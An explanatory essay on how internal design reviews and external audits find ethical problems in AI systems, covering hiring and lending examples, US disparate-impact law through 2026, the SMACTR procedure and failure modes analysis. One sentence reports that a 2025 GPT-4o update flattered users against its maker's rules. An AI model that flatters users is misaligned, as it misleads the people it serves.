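# Finding ethical problems in deployed AI systems: internal design review and external audit

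## What design reviews and external audits examine

In a design review of an AI system, people compare the system's purpose, its makers' choices and the documents they wrote with the values the organisation has declared. In an external audit, outsiders examine the organisation or its product against a stated standard, very often by testing the product as it runs. Device makers were reviewing designs, and government economists were testing landlords for racial discrimination, long before researchers tried either method on machine learning.

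Hiring software gives a good view of what the methods are for. Workday sells software that other companies use to sort job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023; according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that the algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports the accusation that the software blocked the plaintiff from more than 100 jobs before any employer got to consider him. By June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it was clear that the company would have to answer such claims in court. (Having to face a claim is not the same as losing it.)

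If a screener of this kind treated people wrongly, applicants and employers would have trouble telling. An applicant sees only rejections, and even a hundred of them could about as easily come from a thin résumé or a bad year for hiring as from a biased algorithm. An employer sees mostly the candidates who got through. Staff at the vendor can look further, since they know what they built the software to predict, but they may never have checked how it scores older applicants. An outside researcher could submit matched applications that differ only in the age they imply, which would reveal a good deal about how the software scores applicants but very little about why.

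### The terms

An ethical problem is a feature or effect of a system that wrongs people, or harms them without justification, whether or not it breaks a law or a technical requirement. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares AI systems with a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes the whole time, and would still pass an engineer's check for reliability. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes a case on YouTube in 2012 in which no one broke a law. Some uploaders put pictures of cleavage on their videos and marked the videos as responses to popular clips on topical subjects, which made YouTube more likely to recommend them to people who had just watched the news. YouTube's engineers had not intended this. Sandvig and colleagues still thought the pattern deserved scrutiny, although they admitted that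 nobody had measured its consequences.

The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use on people. For a chatbot they are often the same company. In hiring they usually differ. Workday, for example, develops the screener and an employer deploys it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most advanced models, counts a company as deploying a system if it makes the system available for others to use, which would make Workday a deployer too.

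In engineering, a design review is a documented, systematic examination of a design to determine whether its requirements are adequate and whether the design can meet them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) defines the term in similar words. When the aim is to find ethical problems, reviewers also compare the system's purpose and design choices with stated values, such as a company's published AI principles.

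In a behavioural test, testers give a system chosen inputs and judge what it does, without relying on what its makers say about it. Red-teaming is the adversarial version, in which testers look for faults by trying to make the system misbehave.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for collecting evidence and judging how far it satisfies stated criteria, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page. An audit therefore needs a standard and ends in a finding about whether the thing examined meets it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) use this requirement to distinguish audits from impact assessments, which are written forecasts of whom a system may affect and how. An impact assessment can end with an open list of risks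 instead of such a finding.

By that strict standard, a journalist who probes a product without access to its internal workings has run a behavioural test but perhaps not an audit, and Lam and colleagues do not count it as one. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) use a broader definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?* and count such investigations among the most influential audits. Their usage is the common one in the AI literature.

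The AI auditing literature also classifies audits by who conducts them. An organisation's own staff conduct first-party audits, contractors it hires conduct second-party audits, and outsiders with no contractual tie to it conduct third-party audits. ISO defines these terms differently, which can mislead readers of both literatures. Under ISO's scheme, a consultant working on a company's behalf for internal purposes conducts a first-party audit, and "second-party" refers to customers and others with an interest in the organisation. An employer that examined Workday's screener before buying it would clearly be a second party under ISO's scheme. It would have no obvious place in the AI scheme, because it is neither the vendor's contractor nor an outsider unconnected to the vendor.

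### Two questions and four answers

Insiders and outsiders can each examine either the intentions and documents behind an AI system or its behaviour and effects. Much writing on the subject confuses the question of who examines a system with the question of what they examine.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentions and documents** | A company's ethics review of a planned hiring screener | A regulator reading the vendor's internal files |
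| **Behaviour and effects** | A company's own red-teaming before release | A researcher testing the live product with matched applications |

Sandvig and colleagues retell an old case in which outsiders could at first examine only a system's behaviour, and later its design too. American Airlines launched a computer reservation system, SABRE, in 1960, and travel agents came to use it to book flights on many airlines. Employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen. A group inside the company, working on what was called "screen science", then chose sorting criteria that matched the features of American's own flights. Agents and rival airlines discovered this because the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board issued a rule that entitled anyone who asked to the sorting criteria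 and the weight of each.

An internal design review of SABRE would have quickly found the bias, because it was deliberate. American Airlines' president told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for having the system. But internal reviewers judge a design by their organisation's own values, and by American's values at the time they would have had no problem to report.

More recent examples come from hiring tools. In 2018 it became public that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also describe two audits by contractors, who are neither fully internal nor fully external. The screening company pymetrics hired Wilson and Mislove, who examined both the design and the behavior of its system by reading the code and then running the system on deliberately biased data. The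 consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a pymetrics competitor, partly by reading HireVue's documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the company.

External auditors read internal material more often than people tend to assume. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the "notified bodies" of the EU's AI Act, independent organisations that member states appoint to assess certain high-risk systems. Much of their work is checking technical documentation and development procedures, though they may also run tests. Regulators can also investigate narrower questions. The AI Now Institute cites the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms, which was meant to establish whether the company had violated a clearly stated standard. Regulators can examine a system's effects as well as its files. For example, the Ada Lovelace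 Institute (2021) suggests that a regulator might ask whether an online platform's algorithms recommend harmful material to children. The institute added that there was still little agreement on what such an inspection should involve.

### Why the usual comparison goes wrong

People often contrast internal design review with external behavioural testing. Raji and colleagues, for example, wrote that external auditors "can only access model outputs", while internal auditors can see training data and intermediate models. This contrast covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, and leaves out internal behavioural testing and external design review.

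That contrast was a fair description of most outside investigations up to 2020. Companies kept their documents to themselves, so outsiders tested what they could reach. But the difference came from who had access, and access can change. *Frontier AI Auditing* centers its definition of an audit on outsiders who receive "deep, secure access to non-public information". The contrast also describes internal work too narrowly, since the internal audit procedure that Raji and colleagues themselves propose includes a testing stage.

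The diagonal cells differ in both who examines the system and how, so comparing only those two cells cannot show which difference explains a given advantage. The credibility of external audits, for example, comes from the auditors being outsiders rather than from testing. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock explains that first-party auditors do not disclose their findings and second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, so only third parties share their results publicly. A vendor that runs matched applications through its own screener and announces a clean result has used the researcher's technique, but readers cannot know whether it would have announced a bad one.

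An external audit can be weaker evidence than a behavioural test, which shows directly what a system does, because the auditor may only check tests the company ran. Someone who hears that a hiring tool passed an independent audit will probably assume the auditor ran applications through it. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Lam and colleagues, who have performed such audits, wrote their criteria on the assumption that the company does the testing and the auditor checks the evidence it submits. Their reasons are that this costs less at scale and that auditors who ran the tests would have to vouch for the quality of their own work. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. Their arrangement seems defensible where the company's tests are good and the criteria are strict enough to expose bad ones, although the auditor still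 sees only a record of the tool's behaviour.

People misattribute weaknesses in the same way. If an audit is shallow because the auditors lacked access, a law or contract can grant it. Leaving the work to employees would be the remedy if outsiders could only ever examine outputs. When the public distrusts a company's test results, someone else has to run the tests or check them. But if nobody has examined how the screener treats older applicants, having a more independent person read the same design documents will not help much.

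### Where the methods came from

Part of the muddle is historical, because the word "audit" reached AI from two directions.

One line runs through industries that keep records of how they build things. In aerospace, engineers work through a proposed design looking for foreseeable failures before anyone builds it. Makers of medical devices adopted quality audits after a series of disasters in which infusion pumps and autoinjectors failed or people used them wrongly. The FDA's 1997 guidance asks for formal reviews at set points in development, with at least one reviewer who has no direct responsibility for the stage under review. It includes a story about why the choice of reviewers matters. A small manufacturer showed a new device to several surgeons, who thought it was terrific. Only at the final design review did it invite two operating-room nurses, who would be the device's main users,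 and they disliked some of its features. The manufacturer changed the design, late and at some expense. (The American rules have since moved closer to international practice: the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), in force since 2 February 2026, incorporates the international standard for device makers, ISO 13485:2016.)

The internal auditor, an employee with free access to records and people, comes from finance. When accounting systems moved onto computers in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer" until a fraud scandal and new legislation in the 1970s pushed companies towards auditing the systems directly. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, drew on all of these fields when they designed SMACTR, their internal audit procedure for AI.

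The second line comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed what social scientists call the audit study. In the best-known version, which tests hiring, researchers write equivalent résumés, put a name such as Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and send them to real employers at random. If the résumés with names like Emily get more replies, the name is the likely reason. Other studies send trained testers in person to rent a flat or buy a car, but two testers always differ in more than race, which makes the results harder to interpret. Researchers keep the designs simple because the findings are often used in court.

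Researchers were asking similar questions about software before the practice had a general name. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney compared the Google ads that appeared beside different names. According to lecture slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, she found that an ad hinting at an arrest was 25% more likely when the name searched sounded Black rather than white. A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed the audit study as a general method for examining algorithms, but warned that it would have to change. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and no single landlord mattered much to the result. A study of a search engine would in practice be a study of Google, which made it more like investigating a suspect, and they expected companies to fight back.

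"Auditing Algorithms" deliberately extends the word "audit" beyond its meaning in accounting. In the first of its five designs, which is not an experiment, outsiders obtain the code and read it, as the SABRE rule once made possible. According to the paper, this would probably not achieve much alone, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate by race, and what a complex algorithm does depends on its input data.

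## Intention, specification, behaviour and effect

When an AI system discriminates without being instructed to, the fault usually arose somewhere between what its makers wanted and what happens to people. It helps to divide this process into four parts: intention, specification, behaviour and effect.

Suppose a lender builds a model to score loan applications. The intention is what the people in charge want to achieve, such as lending to people who will repay. The specification is the written or coded statement of what the system should do, including its training target, which might be "predict whether the borrower misses a payment in the first year". The behaviour is what the system does with each input, including inputs nobody has tried yet. For example, it might give one application a score of 580. The effect is what then happens to people where the lender uses the system. The applicant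 who scored 580 might rent for another five years or borrow elsewhere at a worse rate.

What the makers intended is technically separate from what they knew or avoided finding out. But a design reviewer looks for evidence of all three in the same files, and all three affect how much the makers are to blame.

A good aim can end up with a bad specification. Nobody can train a model on "will repay" directly, so developers pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. If the proxy is a missed payment, a borrower whose bank fumbled a transfer counts the same as one who ran out of money. (The best-known real case is an American health algorithm whose makers used patients' past costs in place of how ill they were.)

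Bad behaviour can also follow from a good specification. Training is a search for a function that does well on past examples, and usually many functions do about equally well, some by relying on patterns nobody wanted them to use. A company may also have two specifications that conflict, a written one for people to read and a coded one for the training process. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users although the company's written rules for its models prohibited it.

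A system can also behave as specified and still have bad effects. Suppose every bank in a region buys the same model, which predicts default very accurately. Previously, an applicant whom one bank rejected could try another that used different rules. Now they all reject her, so she cannot borrow at all, even though every score meets the specification. Testing the model by itself would miss this harm because it comes from how many banks use the model.

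Intention, specification, behaviour and effect can all match. For example, American Airlines wanted its own flights at the top of the SABRE screen, its sorting criteria put them there, and travel agents booked them.

### Two lenders with the same model

Two hypothetical lenders in one city use exactly the same model. It adds up points for income, debts and repayment history, then takes off 50 if the applicant's postcode is in a district called Eastgate. Both lenders approve anyone with 600 points or more. Three quarters of the city's minority residents live in Eastgate, compared with one in ten of its other residents. An applicant who would have 630 points elsewhere has 580 in Eastgate, so both lenders refuse them.

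A hostile lender may include postcodes in its model to exclude a minority, while a lender seeking accuracy may include them because they improve its predictions, without ever checking who lives in each area.

No test of the models can tell these lenders apart. The two models give the same output for every possible application, so approval rates, error rates and anything else a tester computes from the outputs will also be the same. White-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activations, wouldn't help either, because the models have the same weights.

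The hostile lender's files might contain an email from the head of credit asking for "something that deals with Eastgate". The accuracy-minded lender's files contain a table of results with and without the postcode, and nothing about race.

This works only if the documents are honest. A hostile lender with a good lawyer would write the accuracy-minded lender's memo. So a reviewer should give more weight to things people wrote before they expected anyone to check, and to the options they turned down. Suppose an analyst had offered both lenders a substitute for postcode, such as time in the current job, that predicted default equally well and halved the gap in approvals. The accuracy-minded lender would have no reason to refuse the swap, and the hostile lender would have a strong one. (Making that offer is a behavioural test in its own way, though of the lender and not of the model.)

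In the reverse case, two other lenders have equally good documents, but their models behave differently. Both sets of documents record the same fair-minded aim, training target and list of inputs, sign-off from reviewers who asked sensible questions, and near-identical accuracy on data held back from training. Both teams kept the time of day at which someone applies as an input for catching fraud. One model barely uses it, while the other has learned to mark down applications that arrive at three in the morning, including those from nurses and warehouse staff coming off night shifts. The held-back data included too few of these workers to noticeably change the accuracy figure.

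A reviewer comparing the two files would have no reason to prefer either. She might ask about the time field, but both teams would give her the same truthful answer. A tester who submitted the same application at noon and again at three in the morning would see the difference. If the team then recorded that result, the files would differ too, so a file that includes test results is much more useful to a reviewer than one that contains only aims and plans.

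### The argument for examining intentions

The case of the hostile lender suggests an argument for looking past behaviour:

1. How grave a wrong is, and how much blame people deserve for it, depend partly on what they aimed at, what they knew and what they ignored.
2. Someone looking for ethical problems should want to establish gravity and blame, as well as the fact of harm.
3. Systems that behave identically can come from people with different aims and different knowledge.
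4. So an examination of behaviour alone leaves part of the job undone.

The example of the two lenders establishes premise 3. Premise 2 is easier to dispute. A refused applicant wants the loan, and she may reasonably think that a court can deal with blame later. The best reply is that intentions help to predict what people will do next. If a regulator bans the use of postcodes, the accuracy-minded lender will probably drop the variable, while the hostile lender will look for another with the same effect.

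Another objection, that companies have no intentions, only employees with their own purposes, is only partly true, because organisations do make decisions, and somebody approves them for reasons that often leave evidence. Still, in a large firm, the analyst who added the postcode may have wanted only a better accuracy score. Without a single corporate mind, intention is harder to establish, and reviewers should be wary of inferring it from one angry email.

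Premise 1 is weaker than the claim that intention settles whether an act is permissible. On that stronger view, the accuracy-minded lender may use the model and the hostile lender may not. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued against the general claim in "Self-Defense" (1991). She imagined a pilot who has been ordered to bomb a town containing both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. She thought it would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would be intending as he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. In a later paper she considered a patient in terrible pain that only a lethal dose of morphine can relieve. If intention settled whether a doctor may give the dose, and the only available doctor wanted the patient dead, the patient would have to go on suffering.

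T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguished the permissibility of an act from its meaning, the significance that the agent's reasons have for other people. Intention usually affects an act's meaning and, through it, blame. It affects permissibility mostly indirectly, for example by indicating what the agent is likely to do next.

This seems largely right for the lenders. Whether anyone may use the Eastgate model depends on how much accuracy the postcode adds, how much the model harms the people it excludes, and whether something less harmful would work as well. Those facts are the same for both lenders, so the accuracy-minded lender's good intentions can't justify its use of the model. This seriously limits any design review that stops once it has found that everyone meant well.

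Discrimination is a difficult case for the view, though. Many people think refusing someone a loan because of her race wrongs her in a way that an identical refusal on other grounds would not, and Scanlon himself treated racial discrimination as a case where an agent's reasons can affect whether an act is permissible. Premise 1 is unaffected either way, because it concerns only gravity and blame.

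### The argument for examining behaviour

The night-shift nurses suggest the opposite argument:

1. Systems harm people through what they do, whatever their makers were aiming at.
2. Intention and specification do not fix the behaviour of a learned system. Training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, wrote down or knew about.
3. So a system can harm people while every document about it is in order.
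4. So anyone who wants to find the harm has to examine what the system does.

Developers can remove some faults through careful specification before any test could find them. For example, a model that never receives the time of an application can't mark anyone down for it. Someone might therefore object that premise 2 exaggerates. But careful specification removes only the faults people thought of, and dropping a field doesn't always remove the information, since postcodes can still indicate race.

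A more serious objection concerns the step to 4. Testers can only try a sample of inputs, and without some idea of what the makers were doing they won't know which to try. For example, nobody would think to submit a loan application at three in the morning without a reason to suspect that the time of submission affects the decision. Testers may also need the specification to tell whether a behaviour is a fault or intended. The conclusion still holds, but a tester who has read the list of inputs will usually do better than one who hasn't.

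A system's behaviour is also distinct from its effects. A test shows that an application from Eastgate loses 50 points, but someone still has to find out how many people that turns away and what happens to them. In the example of the region where every bank buys the same model, a tester could examine each bank in turn and report nothing wrong.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in systems), went further in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), using the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. One of his examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage could mend the old ones. The company may have wanted to tie up as little capital in parts as possible, but to Beer, as a customer,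 it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does "bald fact" and a better starting point than attributions of good intention. He also held, in words quoted by Quality Digest, that a good observer will "impute" a purpose to a system from its actions. This position is more modest than the maxim suggests, because it makes purpose depend partly on the observer.

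nelhage (2025), a blogger interested in debugging software, distinguishes two meanings that people have since given the maxim. One is advice to study how a system actually behaves rather than how people believe it behaves. The other is an inference about motive, that if a system keeps doing harm, its designers or operators may want it to. nelhage considers the advice useful but close to a truism, and the inference a heuristic that people can overuse. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, takes a position closer to the inference and recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

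Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" is plainly false. A cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients is trying to cure all of them, but cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit a great deal of carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people around. If a system's purpose were simply whatever it does, nobody could describe any result as a failure or a side effect.

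Several people replied in defence of the idea that a system's purpose is what it does. Reddy argues in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes* that analysing a system's purpose through its behaviour is often a useful heuristic. Alexander answers some of his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One says that management consultants constantly hear a system's stated purpose used as an excuse for leaving it alone, and argues that anyone who keeps a system going once they know its results has tacitly accepted those results as its purpose. Another takes Beer to have meant only that outsiders can't tell which behaviour was intended, and so should treat the system as a black box. Alexander accepts this as a method for specialists, but adds that in ordinary life people do work out intentions. For example, they work out why a government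 restricted chip exports by looking at what officials said they wanted and who lobbied them.

The two lenders' systems do the same thing but, by construction, have different purposes, so a system's purpose is not the same as what it does. An auditor who finds the Eastgate penalty has good evidence about the model but weak evidence about why the penalty is there. Still, the reader who wrote about consultants has a point. Once someone shows the accuracy-minded lender who lives in Eastgate, it can no longer claim not to know, and if it keeps using the postcode when an equally accurate substitute is available, it deserves much more blame than before. Its aim may still be accuracy, just as a bus company that knows about its emissions still aims to run buses.

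### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law distinguishes between intention and effect. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, so a claim depends on intention. Disparate impact means using a rule that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, so a claim can succeed on effects alone. The hostile lender is guilty of disparate treatment, while the accuracy-minded lender is open to a disparate impact claim at most.

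Disparate impact entered employment law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately kept out Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it held that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives. Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, by contrast, requires a discriminatory purpose. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The theory had also spread to housing and credit, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact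 Liability* notes.

Under Title VII, a difference in outcomes is not enough to win a case. The person suing has to show that a particular practice caused the difference. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller difference in outcomes. On Scanlon's approach, whether anyone may use the Eastgate model depends on similar questions.

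On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order required every agency to give low priority to enforcing such liability and to review pending cases that relied on it. It also required the Attorney General to start repealing disparate-impact regulations and to look for grounds to challenge state disparate-impact laws.

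According to the order, the doctrine creates a near-insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and so pushes employers into balancing their workforces by race. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the three steps, which give the employer a full chance to justify itself. The concern about pressure on employers is better founded. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination, since the city had no strong basis for thinking it would have lost.

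*Ricci* is central to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued on 9 June 2026 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion does not reject disparate impact outright but reinterprets it as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, so that an employer is liable only where the effects make a hidden motive seem likely. It therefore treats the effects as evidence about intention, whereas *Griggs* treated them as the problem. A very similar shift leads from Beer's advice to study behaviour to the suspicion about motives.

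In practice the opinion makes these claims much harder to win. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and it reads "necessity" so generously that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any vendor of hiring software could say that of a model that predicts something related to work.

Other agencies moved in the same direction. In December 2025, the Justice Department published a rule rescinding parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law that covers recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department said in June 2026 that it was doing the same, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).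 Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases in August, on the ground that alleging discrimination without intent exceeds its authority. The health department also had a final rule by October, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the agency that matters most for the two lenders. Its final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and business group sued over the change on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending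 Protections*, a press release from lawyers for the plaintiffs. The release describes the old rule as a ban on practices that have discriminatory effects and also lack a legitimate business justification, which is a fairer summary than the executive order's. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts the case as the second challenge.

At the end of 2026, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, but workers can still sue employers over it. The June opinion did not amend Title VII or abolish private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Workers will, however, have less official guidance to rely on. The EEOC has approved a final rule withdrawing the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding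 Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). In credit, it is unclear whether the courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Supreme Court is also due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and the ruling could extend to employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

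Before July, the bureau could have opened a case against either lender based on an outside test that exposed the Eastgate penalty, and each lender would have had to justify using the postcode. Now the bureau needs evidence of intention, so it cannot act against the lender that was aiming for accuracy, and its evidence against the hostile lender would have to come mainly from that lender's own emails. Both lenders probably now have more reason to be careful about what they write down.

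## How an internal design review is carried out

The accuracy-minded lender never asked who lived in Eastgate. In an internal design review, someone has to ask, preferably before the model scores any applicants. SMACTR, the internal audit procedure that Raji and colleagues published in 2020, is a detailed plan for doing so. The name comes from its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. (An artifact is a document or test result that the process leaves behind.)

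A dedicated team of employees works alongside the people building the product and audits it against the company's declared principles. Raji and colleagues call the work "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think AI development needs to slow down somewhat. At each stage, the auditors answer a different question, partly from documents the product team supplies.

| Stage | Question | Auditors write | Product team writes |
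|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What is the system for, and whom might it affect? | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Product requirements; statement of the principles that apply |
| Mapping | Who built what, and how could it fail? | Map of the people involved; interview findings; first analysis of failures | Records of the design so far |
| Artifact collection | Are the records complete, and what do they reveal? | Checklist of expected documents | Model cards and datasheets |
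| Testing | Does the system behave as the principles require? | Results of adversarial tests; chart of ethical risks | |
| Reflection | Should the company launch it, and after what changes? | Final risk analysis; summary report | Plan for fixing the problems, written jointly with the auditors |

### A smile detector, from request to launch

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose five principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. A client that runs photo booths wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

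At the scoping stage the auditors read the client's request, look at similar products and consider who could end up worse off. They do little with the software itself. The booth poses little risk, since a customer might be annoyed or go without a photo. Company X's other invented client wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a mistake could leave a child in danger or break up a family. The auditors also consult independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. The auditors can ask reviewers to look back at their first assessment and say whether they might come to regret it.

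During mapping, the auditors interview the people who built the system, because decisions that each seemed sensible to whoever made them can still combine badly. For the booth, this stage would show that photographing only people who smile excludes, by design, autistic people who express emotion differently, people from cultures where smiling in a formal picture isn't the norm, and customers who want a serious photo. The interviews should also bring out value judgements that the engineers have treated as technical settings. For example, whoever sets the detector's threshold is deciding whether to risk photographing more people who aren't smiling or missing more people who are.

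Next, the auditors check that the documents exist. They may write any missing ones themselves or require the product team to do so. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions on design checklists, because people tick the boxes without thinking. The booth's model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA's datasheet lists nearly 78% of the faces as 45 or younger, so the auditors have a reason to test the model on older faces. The model card describes a different risk, that somebody will later treat a smile as evidence of happiness.

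The auditors interact with the system mostly during the testing stage. They choose images to trigger the failures they have already listed, such as pairs of pictures that differ in a single respect. In the story, the detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the justice principle at risk. It also handles face images, which pose a privacy risk because they are biometric data.

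In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles and take them to the company's leadership. Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces, ask for permission on the screen, leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on, and explain how it stores the pictures. It could then go ahead with the project, whereas the child-abuse project might stall or end at this stage. Leaving the trigger off is probably the most valuable of these changes, because retraining doesn't help a customer who doesn't want to smile. If Company X retrains the model, it should repeat the tests, since the new version may have new faults.

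Finally, a design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, collects the documents so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. When auditors find that a detector works better for some groups than others, engineers will want to know how small the gap has to be, a question Raji and colleagues leave open. Safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate, but nobody has settled on an equivalent for ethics.

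The procedure also fits some companies better than others. It comes from industries that set their requirements before building, whereas AI teams tend to build in quick cycles. Because a model mixes all its data together, a change to one part can alter its behaviour elsewhere, so a review may be a poor guide to how the model behaves a few months later.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

The list of failures that guides the testing comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard tool of safety engineering. The team goes through a design and writes down each way it could fail, what would happen as a result, and usually the likely cause and any existing safeguard. In the traditional version, engineers then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three ratings gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000:

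risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Suppose Company X's auditors rate three failures of the photo booth. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from Raji and colleagues.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera ignores a customer whose smile the model doesn't recognise | 5 | 4 | 8 | 160 |
| Someone steals stored face images | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
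| The camera fires while the customer is talking | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |

Missed smiles rank first, largely because the company would struggle to notice them. The booth keeps no record of a photo it didn't take, and a customer who gives up may not complain. Mistimed photos are more common, but customers see them at once and can try again.

Small changes in the ratings can reorder the ranking. If one auditor rates the likelihood of theft at 3 instead of 2, its product becomes 162 and theft moves to the top. Multiplication also treats the ratings as measured quantities, although nobody can say that a severity of 8 is exactly twice as bad as a severity of 4. It can also give a severe but unlikely failure a low rank. A loose wire that could electrocute someone, with a severity of 10, a likelihood of 1 and a difficulty of 3, would score 30, just below a badly timed photo. The car industry's joint American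 and German handbook of 2019 replaced the product with tables that give severity the most weight.

For ethical problems, averaging the likelihood across customers may matter more than the arithmetic. A likelihood of 4 is an average for all customers. If the detector never recognises a particular woman's smile, she gets no photo on any visit, so her likelihood is 10 and the product is 400. Auditors can partly correct for this by scoring each affected group separately. But the scores still don't show whether people agreed to the risk or gained anything in return, which often determines whether harming them is wrong.

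In 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to ethical risks in large-scale AI products. They use it mainly to choose what to test. Their chart of ethical risks combines only likelihood and severity, and grades each risk high, mid or low. These broad grades avoid false precision, but the chart omits difficulty of detection, which FMEA normally includes. That seems a loss when the people harmed have no way of knowing it.

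### What the other documents make designers state

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. Its writer has to state what the model is for, what assumptions went into it, how the developer tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. To complete one honestly, the accuracy-minded lender would have had to find out how its model treated the minority residents of Eastgate.

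Datasheets do the same job for training data. The idea comes from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Whoever assembles a dataset has to state how they collected it, whether it relates to people and whether the collection went through an ethical review. The lender with the night-shift problem might have learned from a good datasheet that its data included few night workers, but only if someone had recorded when people worked.

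Impact assessments examine how an AI system could affect individuals and society, which model cards and datasheets do not cover well. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 offers guidance on carrying them out. An organisation following it describes the system, its data and the setting where people will use it, then identifies who has a stake, the foreseeable benefits and harms, and likely failures and misuse. It also decides what to do about these and when to repeat the assessment. The standard gives no formula for weighing a benefit to one group against a harm to another, so the organisation has to make that judgement itself.

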